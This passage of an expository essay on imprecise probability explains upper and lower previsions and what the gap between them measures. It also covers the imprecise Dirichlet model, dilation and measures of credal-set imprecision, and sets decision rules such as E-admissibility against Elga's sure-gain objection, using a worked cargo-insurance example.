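and by conjugacy her price for handing it over is 0, the average over the best half. These are exactly the prices of someone on a linear scale whose credal set contains every distribution that at most doubles each of the three probabilities. Fröhlich and Williamson call this "hallucinated ambiguity", because the decision maker treats a known risk as if she were unsure of the probabilities.

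### Changing the size of the stake

If a gap could come from either risk aversion or imprecision, one way to investigate is to change the stake. When a person has a smoothly curved utility function, Bäuerle and Rieder's approximation, rewritten for losses, is

C(X) ≈ E[X] + ½θ·Var(X),

where Var(X), the variance, is the expected squared distance of X from its expectation. For other smooth utility functions, θ is the degree of risk aversion near the expected outcome. Since −X has the same variance as X, the price for handing over the loss is about E[X] − ½θ·Var(X), and the gap is about θ·Var(X). For an even chance of losing 0 or 100, the variance is 2,500, so the approximate gap is 25, close to the exact 24.0.

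Halving a small stake divides its variance by four, so a gap caused by risk aversion shrinks to about a quarter. A gap caused by imprecision on a linear scale only halves, because both prices are positively homogeneous. The table compares a risk-averse person (θ = 0.01) who knows that a coin is fair with the person who prices the stranger's coin at 30 and 70 per 100 units.

| Loss if the coin lands tails | Prices for the fair coin, θ = 0.01 | Gap | Prices for the stranger's coin, linear scale | Gap |
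|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.88 and 5.12 | 0.25 | 3 and 7 | 4 |
| 50 | 21.9 and 28.1 | 6.2 | 15 and 35 | 20 |
| 100 | 38.0 and 62.0 | 24.0 | 30 and 70 | 40 |
| 200 | 56.6 and 143.4 | 86.8 | 60 and 140 | 80 |

The person with no doubts about her coin has the wider gap at a stake of 200, but at a stake of 10 her gap is almost zero, while the other person's is still 40 per cent of the stake.

The same method can separate the two sources of the gap when both are present. With exponential utility, the gap for the whole cargo was 33.3 units. If the owner prices a tenth of the cargo, a loss of (0, 3, 9), her prices are about 1.49 and 4.07, a gap of 2.58. Ten times that is 25.8, already close to the 25 that comes from her three judgements alone.

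The test needs small stakes, because the approximation breaks down for large ones. With θ = 0.01, increasing the loss on tails from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the gap from about 861 to 1,861, so the gap roughly doubles instead of quadrupling. If the stakes are very small, however, a person may round her prices or not bother to think about them.

A more serious difficulty is that some attitudes to risk also produce a gap in proportion to the stake. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair but counts every unit she loses as twice as bad as failing to gain one. To take on a loss of 100 on tails, she asks for 66⅔. She then gains 66⅔ on heads and loses 33⅓ on tails, and because she counts the loss double, the two outcomes balance. By the same reasoning, she pays 33⅓ for a contract that returns 100 on tails. If the stake doubles, both prices double, and so does the gap between them.

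For every loss that depends on this toss, her prices match those of someone with linear utility who gives tails an imprecise probability of 1/3 to 2/3. Her utility function has a kink at zero, so the approximation for small stakes does not apply there. The owner who uses Expected Shortfall also passes the test for imprecision, although she has settled on exact probabilities. A gap that shrinks with the square of the stake is therefore good evidence of ordinary risk aversion, but a gap that shrinks in proportion to the stake could come from a person's attitude to losses rather than from imprecision.

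## What does the gap between the two numbers measure?

Under Walley's assumptions, attitudes to risk add nothing to the gap. The cargo's owner has prices of 15 and 40, and the 25 units between them come from what her three judgements leave open. For any loss X, the gap, or degree of imprecision, is

Δ(X) = P̄(X) − P̲(X) = P̄(X) + P̄(−X).

### How gaps combine

The gap is never negative, because the lower prevision never exceeds the upper. Adding a fixed fee to the loss raises both prices equally, so the gap stays the same. Doubling the loss doubles both prices, and therefore the gap. Replacing X with −X swaps the two terms in the sum above, so an insurance contract that pays out X has the same gap as the loss.

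If we apply subadditivity once to X + Y and once to −X − Y, and add the results, we get

Δ(X + Y) ≤ Δ(X) + Δ(Y).

The left-hand side can be much smaller. Suppose the owner has promised the captain a bonus of 60 units if the cargo arrives undamaged and 30 if the damage is minor. The bonus is a second uncertain loss for her, Y = (60, 30, 0). The expected losses at the corners of her credal set are:

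| Corner | X | Y | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 30 | 37.5 | 67.5 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Gap | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The gap for the two losses combined is smaller than the gap for either one alone. The probabilities that give the cargo its highest expected loss also give the bonus its lowest expected cost, so much of the imprecision cancels. The two losses add up to (60, 60, 90), a certain loss of 60 plus another 30 if the damage is severe. The expected total therefore depends only on the probability of severe damage, which lies between 0 and 1/3.

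A loss Y with a gap of 15 can cancel at most 15 of the cargo's gap of 25. Since X is the sum of X + Y and −Y, subadditivity gives Δ(X) ≤ Δ(X + Y) + Δ(Y), so Δ(X + Y) is at least 25 − 15 = 10. A full insurance policy also has a gap of 25, and it can cancel the cargo's whole gap.

A larger gap does not mean a worse loss. A loss known to be exactly 90 is at least as bad as the cargo's loss in every state, but its gap is 0.

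### One person, many gaps

The owner's judgements were the same in all three columns of the table, but her gaps were 25, 15 and 10. Each gap depends on both what she knows about the states and how the loss varies across them, so its size is defined only for a particular loss.

Dividing the gap by the range of the loss, sup X − inf X, removes the effect of the stake. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 because both prices lie between the best and worst outcomes. For someone with no judgements, it is 1 for every loss that is not constant. For the owner, it is 25/90 ≈ 0.28 for the cargo, 15/60 = 0.25 for the bonus and 10/30 ≈ 0.33 for the two together. The combined loss has the smallest gap but the largest ratio, because adding the bonus to the cargo reduces the range by a larger proportion than the gap.

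For some people, the ratio of the gap to the range is the same for every loss. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) calculate gaps for the ε-contamination model from robust statistics in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*. In this model, a person gives weight 1 − ε to one probability distribution and lets the remaining weight ε go to any distribution. Her upper prevision is (1 − ε)E[X] + ε·sup X, her lower prevision is (1 − ε)E[X] + ε·inf X, and her gap is ε times the range. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the cargo and ε = 0.1, her prices are 24.3 and 33.3. We could call 0.1 her degree of imprecision. The owner's ratio varies between losses because her judgements restrict some probabilities more than others.

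### Unfinished thought and missing evidence

Walley wants a measure of uncertainty that can represent ignorance, limited or conflicting information, and imprecise assessments. Miranda divides these sources of imprecision into two kinds. Indeterminacy means a person has no preference between some bets because her information is scarce or conflicting. Incompleteness means she has not worked out or stated her opinion exactly, perhaps because she lacks introspection, a method of assessment or computing power.

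The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complains that Bayesians often confuse incompleteness with indeterminacy. They can accept that nobody can measure a person's probabilities exactly, since that only makes the measurement incomplete, but their ideals conflict with the claim that her probabilities ought to be indeterminate. De Finetti and Savage's triangle illustrates incompleteness because its area is definite but uncalculated, while Walley's comparison with Aristotle's lifetime illustrates indeterminacy.

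You cannot tell from the size of the gap which kind is present. Suppose two owners both start with prices of 15 and 40 for the cargo. The first has always thought that the probability of severe damage is at least 1/10, but she says so only when someone asks her. The second has no view until a harbour master gives her evidence of storms on the route, and she then makes the same judgement. In both cases the lower prevision rises to 21, calculated with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the gap falls from 25 to 19.

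An interviewer could ask an owner to think again without giving her any new information. If her gap narrows, some of it was incompleteness. Any gap that remains may be indeterminacy, or the interviewer may have asked the wrong questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley suggests that most models capture only part of a person's dispositions to bet. Further judgements consistent with those she has already made can narrow her gap but never widen it, so a measured gap is best read as an upper limit on her indeterminacy.

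Part of the gap can also come from suspicion of whoever is offering the trade, as with the stranger's coin. The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* compares the two prices to a dealer's buying and selling prices, and its subtitle calls the spread between them a measure of "adversariality". The part due to suspicion would disappear if the owner trusted the other party, even if she had learned nothing new about the ship.

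### An index of information

If scarce evidence makes gaps wide, it is tempting to read the amount of evidence from the gap. Coolen, in *A Note on Bayesian Decision Theory with Imprecise Prior Probabilities*, describes an index that Walley proposed for the amount of information about an event A:

I(A) = 1/Δ(A) − 1.

The index is 0 when the interval runs from 0 to 1, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks to 0. The owner's gaps are 1/3 for severe damage, 1/4 for minor damage and 1/6 for no damage, so her indices are 2, 3 and 5. Justifying this formula requires a model that connects the gap to a number of observations.

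Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model does this. Bernard (2006) explains it in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* with Walley's example of a bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws six marbles (blue, green, blue, blue, green, red) and wants the probability that the next one is red.

An ordinary Bayesian could start with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about proportions. She chooses an expected proportion t of red marbles and a weight s for this initial opinion. After n draws, a of them red, her probability that the next marble is red is

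(a + s·t)/(n + s).

This is the probability she would get by adding s imaginary marbles to the sample, with a proportion t of them red. Walley keeps s fixed but lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so that either none or all of the imaginary marbles may be red. The lower and upper probabilities are therefore

a/(n + s) and (a + s)/(n + s),

and Δ = s/(n + s). Before the first draw, they are 0 and 1. After the six draws they are 1/7 and 2/7 if s = 1, or 1/8 and 3/8 if s = 2.

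Putting this gap into Walley's formula gives

I = (n + s)/s − 1 = n/s.

In this model, the index is the number of observations divided by s. With s = 2, the first hundred draws narrow the gap from 1 to about 0.020 and the next hundred narrow it only to about 0.010, but each hundred adds 50 to the index. Coolen offers a theoretical argument for the formula elsewhere but says that it needs more research.

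Suppose the cargo's owner finds records of 18 comparable voyages, 9 with no damage, 6 with minor damage and 3 with severe damage. If she replaces her three judgements with this model and sets s = 2, her prices for the cargo are 22.5 and 31.5. The gap of 9 is 2/20 of the range, and it would be the same fraction of the range for any other loss that depends on this voyage. The model's probabilities for the next voyage are those of an ε-contamination model centred on the observed frequencies, with ε = s/(n + s).

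No single number of voyages corresponds to her original indices of 2, 3 and 5. With s = 2, they would represent 4, 6 and 10 voyages respectively, but a record of voyages contains the same number of observations for every kind of damage.

### Choosing s

As Bernard points out, s is the number of observations needed to halve the initial gap. If s is close to 0, the person learns too quickly, and a single red marble almost convinces her that the next will be red. If s is extremely large, she hardly learns. Bernard reports suggested values of 1 and 2 for s.

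One argument for setting s to at least 1 comes from conventional statistical tests. In Bernard's example, eight of ten trials succeed, and the hypothesis is that the chance of success is at most 1/2. A conventional test calculates how probable a result this extreme would be if the chance were exactly 1/2. The answer ranges from 11/1024 to 56/1024 (about 0.011 to 0.055), depending on the rule for ending the trials and on whether "extreme" includes the observed result itself. The model with s = 1 gives exactly these two numbers as the lower and upper probabilities of the hypothesis. A smaller s would give a range that leaves out some of the conventional answers.

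Another way to choose s is to decide how much the first observation should reduce the gap. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) describes a reduction to one half as a frequent choice, which means s = 1 for the marbles. The paper studies the probability that one uncertain quantity is no greater than another. In that problem, the gap after one observation of each quantity is (s² + 2s)/(s + 1)², which equals one half when s ≈ 0.41, so the same principle leads to different values of s in different problems.

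Larger values of s may be appropriate in engineering. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, consider a system with four redundant components and find values of s from 1 to 10 reasonable. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. If the analyst starts from complete ignorance, the upper probability that the next failure involves all four components is 2/38 ≈ 0.05 with s = 2, but 10/46 ≈ 0.22 with s = 10. The records are the same in both cases, so an index of information calculated from the gap partly reflects the analyst's choice of s.

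### When the evidence conflicts

In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the gap depends only on n and s, so it does not widen when the data contradict the initial opinion. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, show that this weakness remains if we restrict t to a narrower interval but still fix the weight of the initial opinion.

Suppose an expert puts the probability of an undamaged arrival between 0.6 and 0.8, and the owner gives this opinion the same weight as ten observed voyages. She then observes ten actual voyages.

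| Undamaged arrivals in ten voyages | Weight fixed at 10 | Weight anywhere from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.40 |

With a fixed weight, the gap halves from 0.2 to 0.1 in both cases. But ten damaged cargoes in a row should make the owner doubt either the expert or the relevance of the new voyages. The interval from 0.30 to 0.40 also contains neither the expert's figures nor the observed frequency. To address this, Walter and Coolen let the weight vary too. The gap then grows to 0.3 when the data contradict the expert and still shrinks when they agree. Walter and Coolen also propose a more elaborate set of initial distributions, for which strong agreement reduces the gap further.

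However, if conflict affects gaps in this way, they no longer measure the amount of evidence. In Coolen's invented example, several experts estimate the probability that a machine part will fail within 24 months. Expert B's interval is 0.60 to 0.78 and expert C's is 0.80 to 0.96. Someone who wants to accept only bets that both experts would accept must use 0.60 and 0.96. Her gap is 0.36, about twice either expert's. By Walley's index she has 1.8 units of information, while B has 4.6 and C has 5.3, even though she has heard everything both experts had to report.

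She could use the stricter limit from each side instead, but then her lower probability of 0.80 would exceed her upper probability of 0.78, and someone betting against her could guarantee her a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection with two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about which way a coin is biased. A wide gap may be the right response to their testimony, but it does not mean there is little testimony. To record both the amount of evidence and the degree of conflict, we need at least two numbers.

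### Dilation

New evidence can widen a gap even when nobody disagrees. In Walley's example of two fair coin tosses with an unknown relation, let w be the probability that the results match. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | w/2 | (1 − w)/2 |
| First toss tails | (1 − w)/2 | w/2 |

The first column adds up to 1/2 for every w, so a loss of 100 units if the second toss lands heads has a single price of 50. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that the second does too is w, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the person's prices become 0 and 100. If the first toss lands tails, the probability that the second lands heads is 1 − w, which gives the same two prices.

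Dilation occurs when an interval widens whatever the observation turns out to be. This is a stronger condition than widening after one particular report. If the cargo's owner hears that there is some damage, her expected loss lies between 30 and 60, so the gap grows from 25 to 30. But this is not dilation, because a report of no damage would have reduced the gap to 0.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) calls dilation unsettling because we expect learning to sharpen inferences in at least some situations. When the person sees the first toss, her information about the second falls from infinity to 0 on Walley's index, although she has forgotten nothing.

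The philosopher Roger White uses this to argue against imprecise probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses his argument. He appeals to the principle of reflection, which requires people to match their present beliefs to the beliefs they expect to have later. The person knows that her interval for the second toss will be 0 to 1 whatever happens on the first, so White argues that it should be 0 to 1 already.

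One reply is that her two possible future states differ, even though the intervals are the same. If a distribution in her credal set gives heads on the second toss a probability of w after a first head, it gives heads a probability of 1 − w after a first tail. The average of w and 1 − w is 1/2, so every distribution in the set obeys the reflection principle.

The new imprecision arises because two gaps that cancelled before the first toss no longer do. Losing 100 on the second head is the same as losing 100 on two heads and losing 100 on a tail followed by a head. Each of these two losses has a gap of 50, but the gaps cancel completely, just as the captain's bonus cancelled part of the cargo's gap. Once the first toss lands heads, the loss on a tail followed by a head can't occur, so it no longer cancels the imprecision of the loss on two heads. The person's loss now depends only on whether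 the two results match, about which she was always completely ignorant.

I find this a good defence of her prices, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a narrow gap is a sign of plentiful evidence. Her original gap of 0 was based on what she knew about each toss separately and did not reflect her ignorance about the pair.

Dilation can also lead to worse decisions. In a case from *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), a person has to predict whether an event will occur and knows that its probability is 1/3. If she always predicts that it won't, she is wrong a third of the time. But if she first observes something whose connection with the event is entirely unknown, her interval dilates to 0 to 1. If she then guards against the worst case, she predicts at random and is wrong half the time, so she would have done better not to look. This conflicts with a result by the statistician I. J.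 Good, which implies, roughly, that a person with precise probabilities should never expect free information to leave her worse off. The harm depends on when she applies the worst-case rule, however. If she decides in advance how to respond to each observation, she can choose to ignore them all.

Some researchers would change the model or the updating rule instead. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) suggests that the intervals look too precise before dilation, too imprecise after it, or both, and adds further levels of probability above the first. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies other ways of updating, which can produce the opposite of dilation, where the set narrows whatever is observed. But *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* finds this just as troubling, because a gap that is certain to shrink seems to create knowledge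 "out of thin air". Other updating rules also give up coherence in Walley's theory, which requires the prices before and after an observation to be linked by a generalised form of Bayes' rule. That rule produces the dilation in the coin example.

### Measuring a whole credal set

Since a gap describes only one loss, several researchers have looked for a single number that describes all of a person's imprecision. Bronevich and Lepskiy (2007), in *Measuring Uncertainty with Imprecision Indices*, set three requirements. The number should be 0 for precise probabilities and 1 for complete ignorance, and it should never fall when the lower probabilities fall. Their simplest indices have the form

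1 − Σ m(B)·P̲(B),

where the weights m(B) are non-negative and, for each state, the weights of the events that contain it add up to 1. If we give a weight of 1 to A and to not-A, the index is 1 − P̲(A) − P̲(not-A), which is the gap for A. If we instead give a weight of 1 to each separate state, the cargo owner's index is 1 − 1/3 − 1/4 − 0 = 5/12.

Maximum Mean Imprecision, proposed by Chau and colleagues in 2025, is the largest gap within a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only the cargo's loss, the measure is that loss's gap, 25. If the class contains all events, the owner's value is 1/3, the gap for severe damage. This version is useful for prices because no loss can have a gap larger than 1/3 of its range. The combined loss from the cargo and the bonus has a gap of exactly 1/3 of its range.

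With 100 states there are 2¹⁰⁰ events to check, so Chau and colleagues also give an upper bound that is quick to compute, 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the separate states. This is the index that came to 5/12 for the owner.

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) applies the measure to credal sets that consist of two distributions and all their mixtures. The largest gap for an event is then half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The credal set for the two coin tosses is of this kind, with endpoints (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), so the value is 1. Someone completely ignorant about both tosses would also score 1, although she could not name a single price for heads on either toss. The value remains 1 after the first toss, so by this measure the dilation adds no imprecision.

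Two older measures do separate these people. The generalised Hartley measure starts from the idea that someone who knows only that the truth is one of k states lacks log₂ k bits of information. It splits the lower probabilities into weights, which can be negative, on sets of states. It then multiplies each set's weight by log₂ of the number of states in the set and adds up the results. The other measure is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among the distributions in the credal set.

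| Measure | Cargo, three judgements | Two tosses, relation unknown | Two tosses, complete ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap for an event | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Quick upper bound | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalised Hartley (bits) | 0.37 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Entropy difference (bits) | 0.58 | 1 | 2 |

Two events can have the same gap but very different entropy differences. The gap is 0.1 both for an event with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 and for one with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The entropy difference is only 0.007 bits for the first event, because entropy hardly changes near 1/2, but 0.32 bits for the second.

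Chau and colleagues compared these measures on classifiers that can decline to answer when their imprecision is high. They built credal sets from ten predictors with different settings and checked how accuracy improved as the classifier skipped its most uncertain cases. In problems with 7, 10 and 100 classes, their measures performed better than the entropy difference. Where they could compute the generalised Hartley measure, it performed almost identically to theirs. This is good evidence that disagreement among predictors helps identify likely errors. It is weaker evidence about ignorance, because ten predictors trained on the same unrepresentative data can agree and all be wrong.

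Papers from 2026 use different measures. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) uses three, based on nonspecificity, entropy, and gaps between upper and lower expectations, and treats them as summaries of different aspects of a credal set. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) defines its measures on the credal set itself rather than on the probabilities of events, and requires that enlarging the set never reduce the measured uncertainty.

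A measure can meet this requirement and still give two different credal sets the same value. The owner's triangular credal set lies inside the five-cornered set that her event probabilities alone produce. The larger set has 11/6 times the area, but all four measures in the table give both sets the same value. Area would distinguish them, but it fails for the two coin tosses because their credal set is a line segment, which has no area. The gap for a suitable loss avoids both problems. For the even bet G2, which compares no damage with minor damage, the gap is 1/4 under the three judgements and 5/12 under the event probabilities alone.

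## What should a person do when the price on offer lies inside the gap?

An insurer offers to cover the cargo for 25, which is between the owner's prices of 15 and 40 for the uncertain loss X. Her judgements therefore commit her neither to buying the policy nor to declining it. She can't avoid the choice by putting it off, because she keeps X while she waits.

### Five rules

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares five rules for people who have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Restated for losses, they give the owner these answers:

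| Rule | What it permits | X or a certain loss of 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the upper prevision | The option whose highest expected loss is smallest | 25 |
| Minimise the lower prevision | The option whose lowest expected loss is smallest | X |
| Maximality | Any option, unless another has a smaller expected loss under every probability in the credal set | Either |
| E-admissibility | Any option that has the smallest expected loss under at least one probability in the set | Either |
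| Interval dominance | Any option, unless another's upper prevision is below its lower prevision | Either |

Minimising the upper prevision means choosing by the worst case. Troffaes compares it to a game against nature, in which nature picks the probabilities in the set that are worst for the owner. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed versions of this rule in the 1980s. This is also the rule that makes 40 a true certainty equivalent for the cargo.

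Because the rule depends only on the worst case, a new judgement can restore an option it had excluded. If the owner becomes sure that severe damage will not occur, the only probabilities left in her credal set are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The cargo's expected loss is then 15, and she should decline the policy. Under maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance, new judgements can only remove options.

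Minimising the lower prevision, the optimist's rule, is hard to defend as a general policy. An owner with no judgements has a lower prevision of 0 for the loss of the cargo, so she would refuse to insure it at any positive premium.

Maximality, Walley's own rule, adds almost nothing to the theory, because it excludes an option only if the owner would pay to exchange it for another. E-admissibility, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and to Levi, requires a choice to be the best according to some probability in the set. Levi then allows the person to choose among the remaining options using further conditions that depend on their values. For example, the owner could choose the option with the lowest upper prevision, and so buy the policy.

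Interval dominance is the quickest rule because it uses only the two prices of each option. With ten options, Troffaes's formulas require calculating 20 prices for interval dominance and 90 for maximality. But interval dominance can keep options that are clearly worse. Suppose someone offers the owner a side contract that costs her 5 if there is no damage and saves her 1 otherwise, which would turn X into (5, 29, 89). The prices of this new loss are 17 and 41. The interval between them overlaps X's interval of 15 to 40, so interval dominance permits the contract. Yet the new loss has an expected value at least 1 unit higher than X's under every probability in her set. To compare two uncertain losses properly, she needs the upper prevision of the difference between them.

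### A third option

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options but can disagree when there are three. Suppose the owner must take on exactly one of X, the captain's bonus Y = (60, 30, 0), and a certain loss of 36. The last column of the table shows what she would expect to lose if she let a fair coin choose between X and Y.

| Corner of the credal set | X | Y | Certain loss | Coin toss |
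|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 15 | 45 | 36 | 30 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 30 | 37.5 | 36 | 33.75 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 40 | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| Upper prevision | 40 | 45 | 36 | 35 |

Without the coin, worst-case choice selects the certain loss of 36. Maximality permits all three options, since none has a smaller expected loss than another at every corner. E-admissibility excludes only the certain loss. The expected losses of X and Y never average more than 35, so at least one of them is below 36 whatever the probabilities are. Wheeler describes a similar example by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, in which worst-case choice selects the one option that E-admissibility rules out.

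If the owner may decide by tossing the coin, maximality also excludes the certain loss. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when people can choose at random among their options, and he considers it an advantage of E-admissibility that it excludes the certain loss even without the coin.

Another argument for E-admissibility concerns paying for useless information. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, discuss Seidenfeld's principle that nobody should pay to learn about one event in order to choose between bets on an unrelated one. In their example, a doctor who violates the principle pays to let the weather at the South Pole decide the treatment of a patient in Brussels. Suppose the owner must choose between X and Y, and someone offers to toss a coin to decide for a fee of 1. The toss and the fee together have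 an upper prevision of 36, so worst-case choice requires her to pay. Maximality permits her to pay, but E-admissibility forbids it because either X or Y is always at least as good as the average of the two, and the fee makes the toss worse than that average.

### Two refusals and a sure gain

These rules apply to one choice at a time. The best-known objection to imprecise probabilities concerns a series of choices. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga considers two bets on rain. One loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the other wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather.

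Suppose a merchant with no stake in the ship makes the same three judgements as the owner. A broker offers her 30 to take on the loss X. Whatever she answers, he will then offer her a policy that pays out X, for a premium of 20. She knows this beforehand and learns nothing about the ship between the offers.

| | No damage | Minor damage | Severe damage | Upper prevision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes on X for 30 | −30 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
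| Buys the policy for 20 | 20 | −10 | −70 | 5 |
| Does both | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Each deal has a positive upper prevision, so her judgements do not commit her to either, and she may refuse both. If she does, she gains nothing, when she could have been certain of gaining 10.

Her prices are still coherent, because coherence does not require someone who accepts the sum of two deals to accept either one alone. Here each deal has a gap of 25, and the two gaps cancel completely in the sum.

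Someone with a single price for X would accept at least one of the deals, because every number is either below 30 or above 20. If her price is below 30, she takes on X, and if it is above 20, she buys the policy. But when a loss has a gap, a broker can always find two offers inside it that the person may refuse, and by refusing both she can give up a sure gain of any amount less than the width of the gap. Wheeler says that a person with two prices must avoid a sure loss but may forgo a sure gain.

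The timing of the offers matters. If the broker offered the merchant both deals at once, she would have four options, and refusing both would leave her 10 units worse off in every state than accepting both, so all five rules exclude refusing both. But if he makes the offers in turn and she has already refused X, her remaining choice is between 0 and 20 − X, and neither is better in every state.

Elga finds it absurd that a perfectly rational person could refuse both deals, and he concludes that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities. This still allows two people with the same evidence to have different probabilities, as long as each person's are precise.

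Elga rejects maximality and E-admissibility because they permit both refusals. A stricter rule would treat the midpoint of the interval as a single price. The merchant's midpoint for X is 27.5, so she would accept both deals. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of an interval, because if the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45 per cent, it is also too thin to require someone to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45.

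The midpoint rule has a worse fault, which Elga acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting the philosopher Sarah Moss. People who follow the rule do not always bet like someone with precise probabilities. In the cargo example, the midpoint prices are 11.25 for minor damage alone and 15 for severe damage alone, a total of 26.25, but the midpoint price for both together is 27.5. A broker could pay the merchant 26.25 to take on the two losses separately and then charge her 27.5 to take them back together. She would lose 1.25 whatever happened to the ship.

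### Bringing the second answer into line

Several replies to Elga let the merchant refuse either deal but not both. One proposal is that refusing a deal changes her opinions. When she refuses to take on X for 30, she discards every probability under which X has an expected loss below 30. Her interval narrows from 15–40 to 30–40, and she buys the policy. Elga objects that she has learned nothing about the ship. He compares her to someone who becomes confident of rain because she put on a poncho, and would have become confident of dry weather if she had put on a suede jacket.

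Another proposal is that the merchant keeps her opinions but, when she refuses X, also decides to buy the policy and then sticks to that decision. In a variant, the sequence is judged as a whole, so each refusal is permissible but refusing both is not. Elga answers both proposals by comparing her with a second merchant, who is offered only the policy and may refuse it. Once the first merchant has refused X, she faces the same possible gains and losses as the second, and by assumption she cares about nothing else. Elga therefore sees no reason why she should be rationally required to buy the policy when the second merchant is not, and he finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

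Philosophers called resolute choice theorists reply that people who keep their plans do better. In this case they are right, since a merchant who always follows through never gives up the sure gain. That gives her a reason to be someone who keeps plans, but when the policy is offered, her judgements still do not favour buying it.

### Looking ahead

The merchant could also take her own later behaviour into account. Suppose she always minimises the upper prevision of her total position and knows that she will go on doing so. These are the upper previsions she can end up with:

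| | Refuses the policy | Buys the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Has taken on X for 30 | 10 | −10 |
| Has refused X | 0 | 5 |

She will buy the policy if she takes on X and refuse it if she doesn't. When she decides on X, she is therefore choosing between a certain gain of 10 and nothing, so she accepts both deals. In his errata, Elga concedes that his argument fails against worst-case choice for this reason, and he credits the point to Seidenfeld and to Sahlin and Weirich.

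The optimist's rule also avoids this problem. A merchant who minimises the lower prevision refuses X and buys the policy, which has an expected gain of 20 in the best case.

In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) explains why the same reply is not available under the permissive rules. Once the merchant has taken on X, maximality and E-admissibility allow her either to buy the policy or to go without it, so she cannot work out in advance what she will do.

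Mahtani thinks the reply also fails for worst-case choice. In her view, a mark of imprecise probabilities is that people respond to offers inside the gap on a whim, as they might if asked whether a large jar held at least 150 sweets. They could easily have answered differently on the same evidence, so they can't predict their own answers. This is a plausible account of ordinary people, but it doesn't apply to someone who has adopted worst-case choice as a policy and always follows it. Such a person has a definite answer to every offer, just as she would under the midpoint rule. Mahtani's objection shows that this answer comes from the person's policy and not from her evidence.

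In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) offers another rule that gives the intuitive answer in Elga's case. He then describes a more elaborate series of choices that he thinks is harder for defenders of imprecise probabilities to handle.

### Are the refusals irrational?

The remaining reply is that the merchant may refuse both deals. Levi accepts this consequence of his theory because he does not think a person must use the same probability in two separate decisions. Elga also quotes Seidenfeld's remark that "cowards may be rational". Seidenfeld was responding to a definition he had heard attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who would bet neither on an event nor against it at odds of 1:2.

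Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that permit both refusals. They also point out that an argument like Elga's would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong.

Elga admits he has no further argument for his premise and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly. Mahtani agrees with him that refusing both deals would be "a stupid thing to do". After all, the merchant knew from the start that she could have 10 units for certain. The best defence of refusing both is that neither refusal was a mistake when she made it. When she refused X, she could still have bought the policy, and when she refused the policy, the sure gain was no longer available. This defence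 is weaker if she could foresee both refusals and could easily have committed herself to accepting.

### Worst-case choice over time

Looking ahead protects worst-case choice from Elga's argument, but it does not prevent conflicts between a person's plans and her later choices. Suppose the merchant will receive only one of the two offers, and a fair coin will decide which. Before the toss, she considers a plan to accept whichever offer comes. In every state, her expected loss is

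½(X − 30) + ½(20 − X) = −5.

The plan has an upper prevision of −5, so she prefers it to refusing. But once the coin has landed, the deal she faces has an upper prevision of either 10 or 5, so under worst-case choice she refuses it, even though the toss gave her no information about the ship. Before the toss, she would have paid up to 5 units for someone to hold her to her plan.

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, in *Choosing How to Choose*, find a similar conflict in decision theories that allow for attitudes to risk. When a person has certain beliefs about which decisions they will face, these theories recommend particular choices but also recommend against the strategy of making them.

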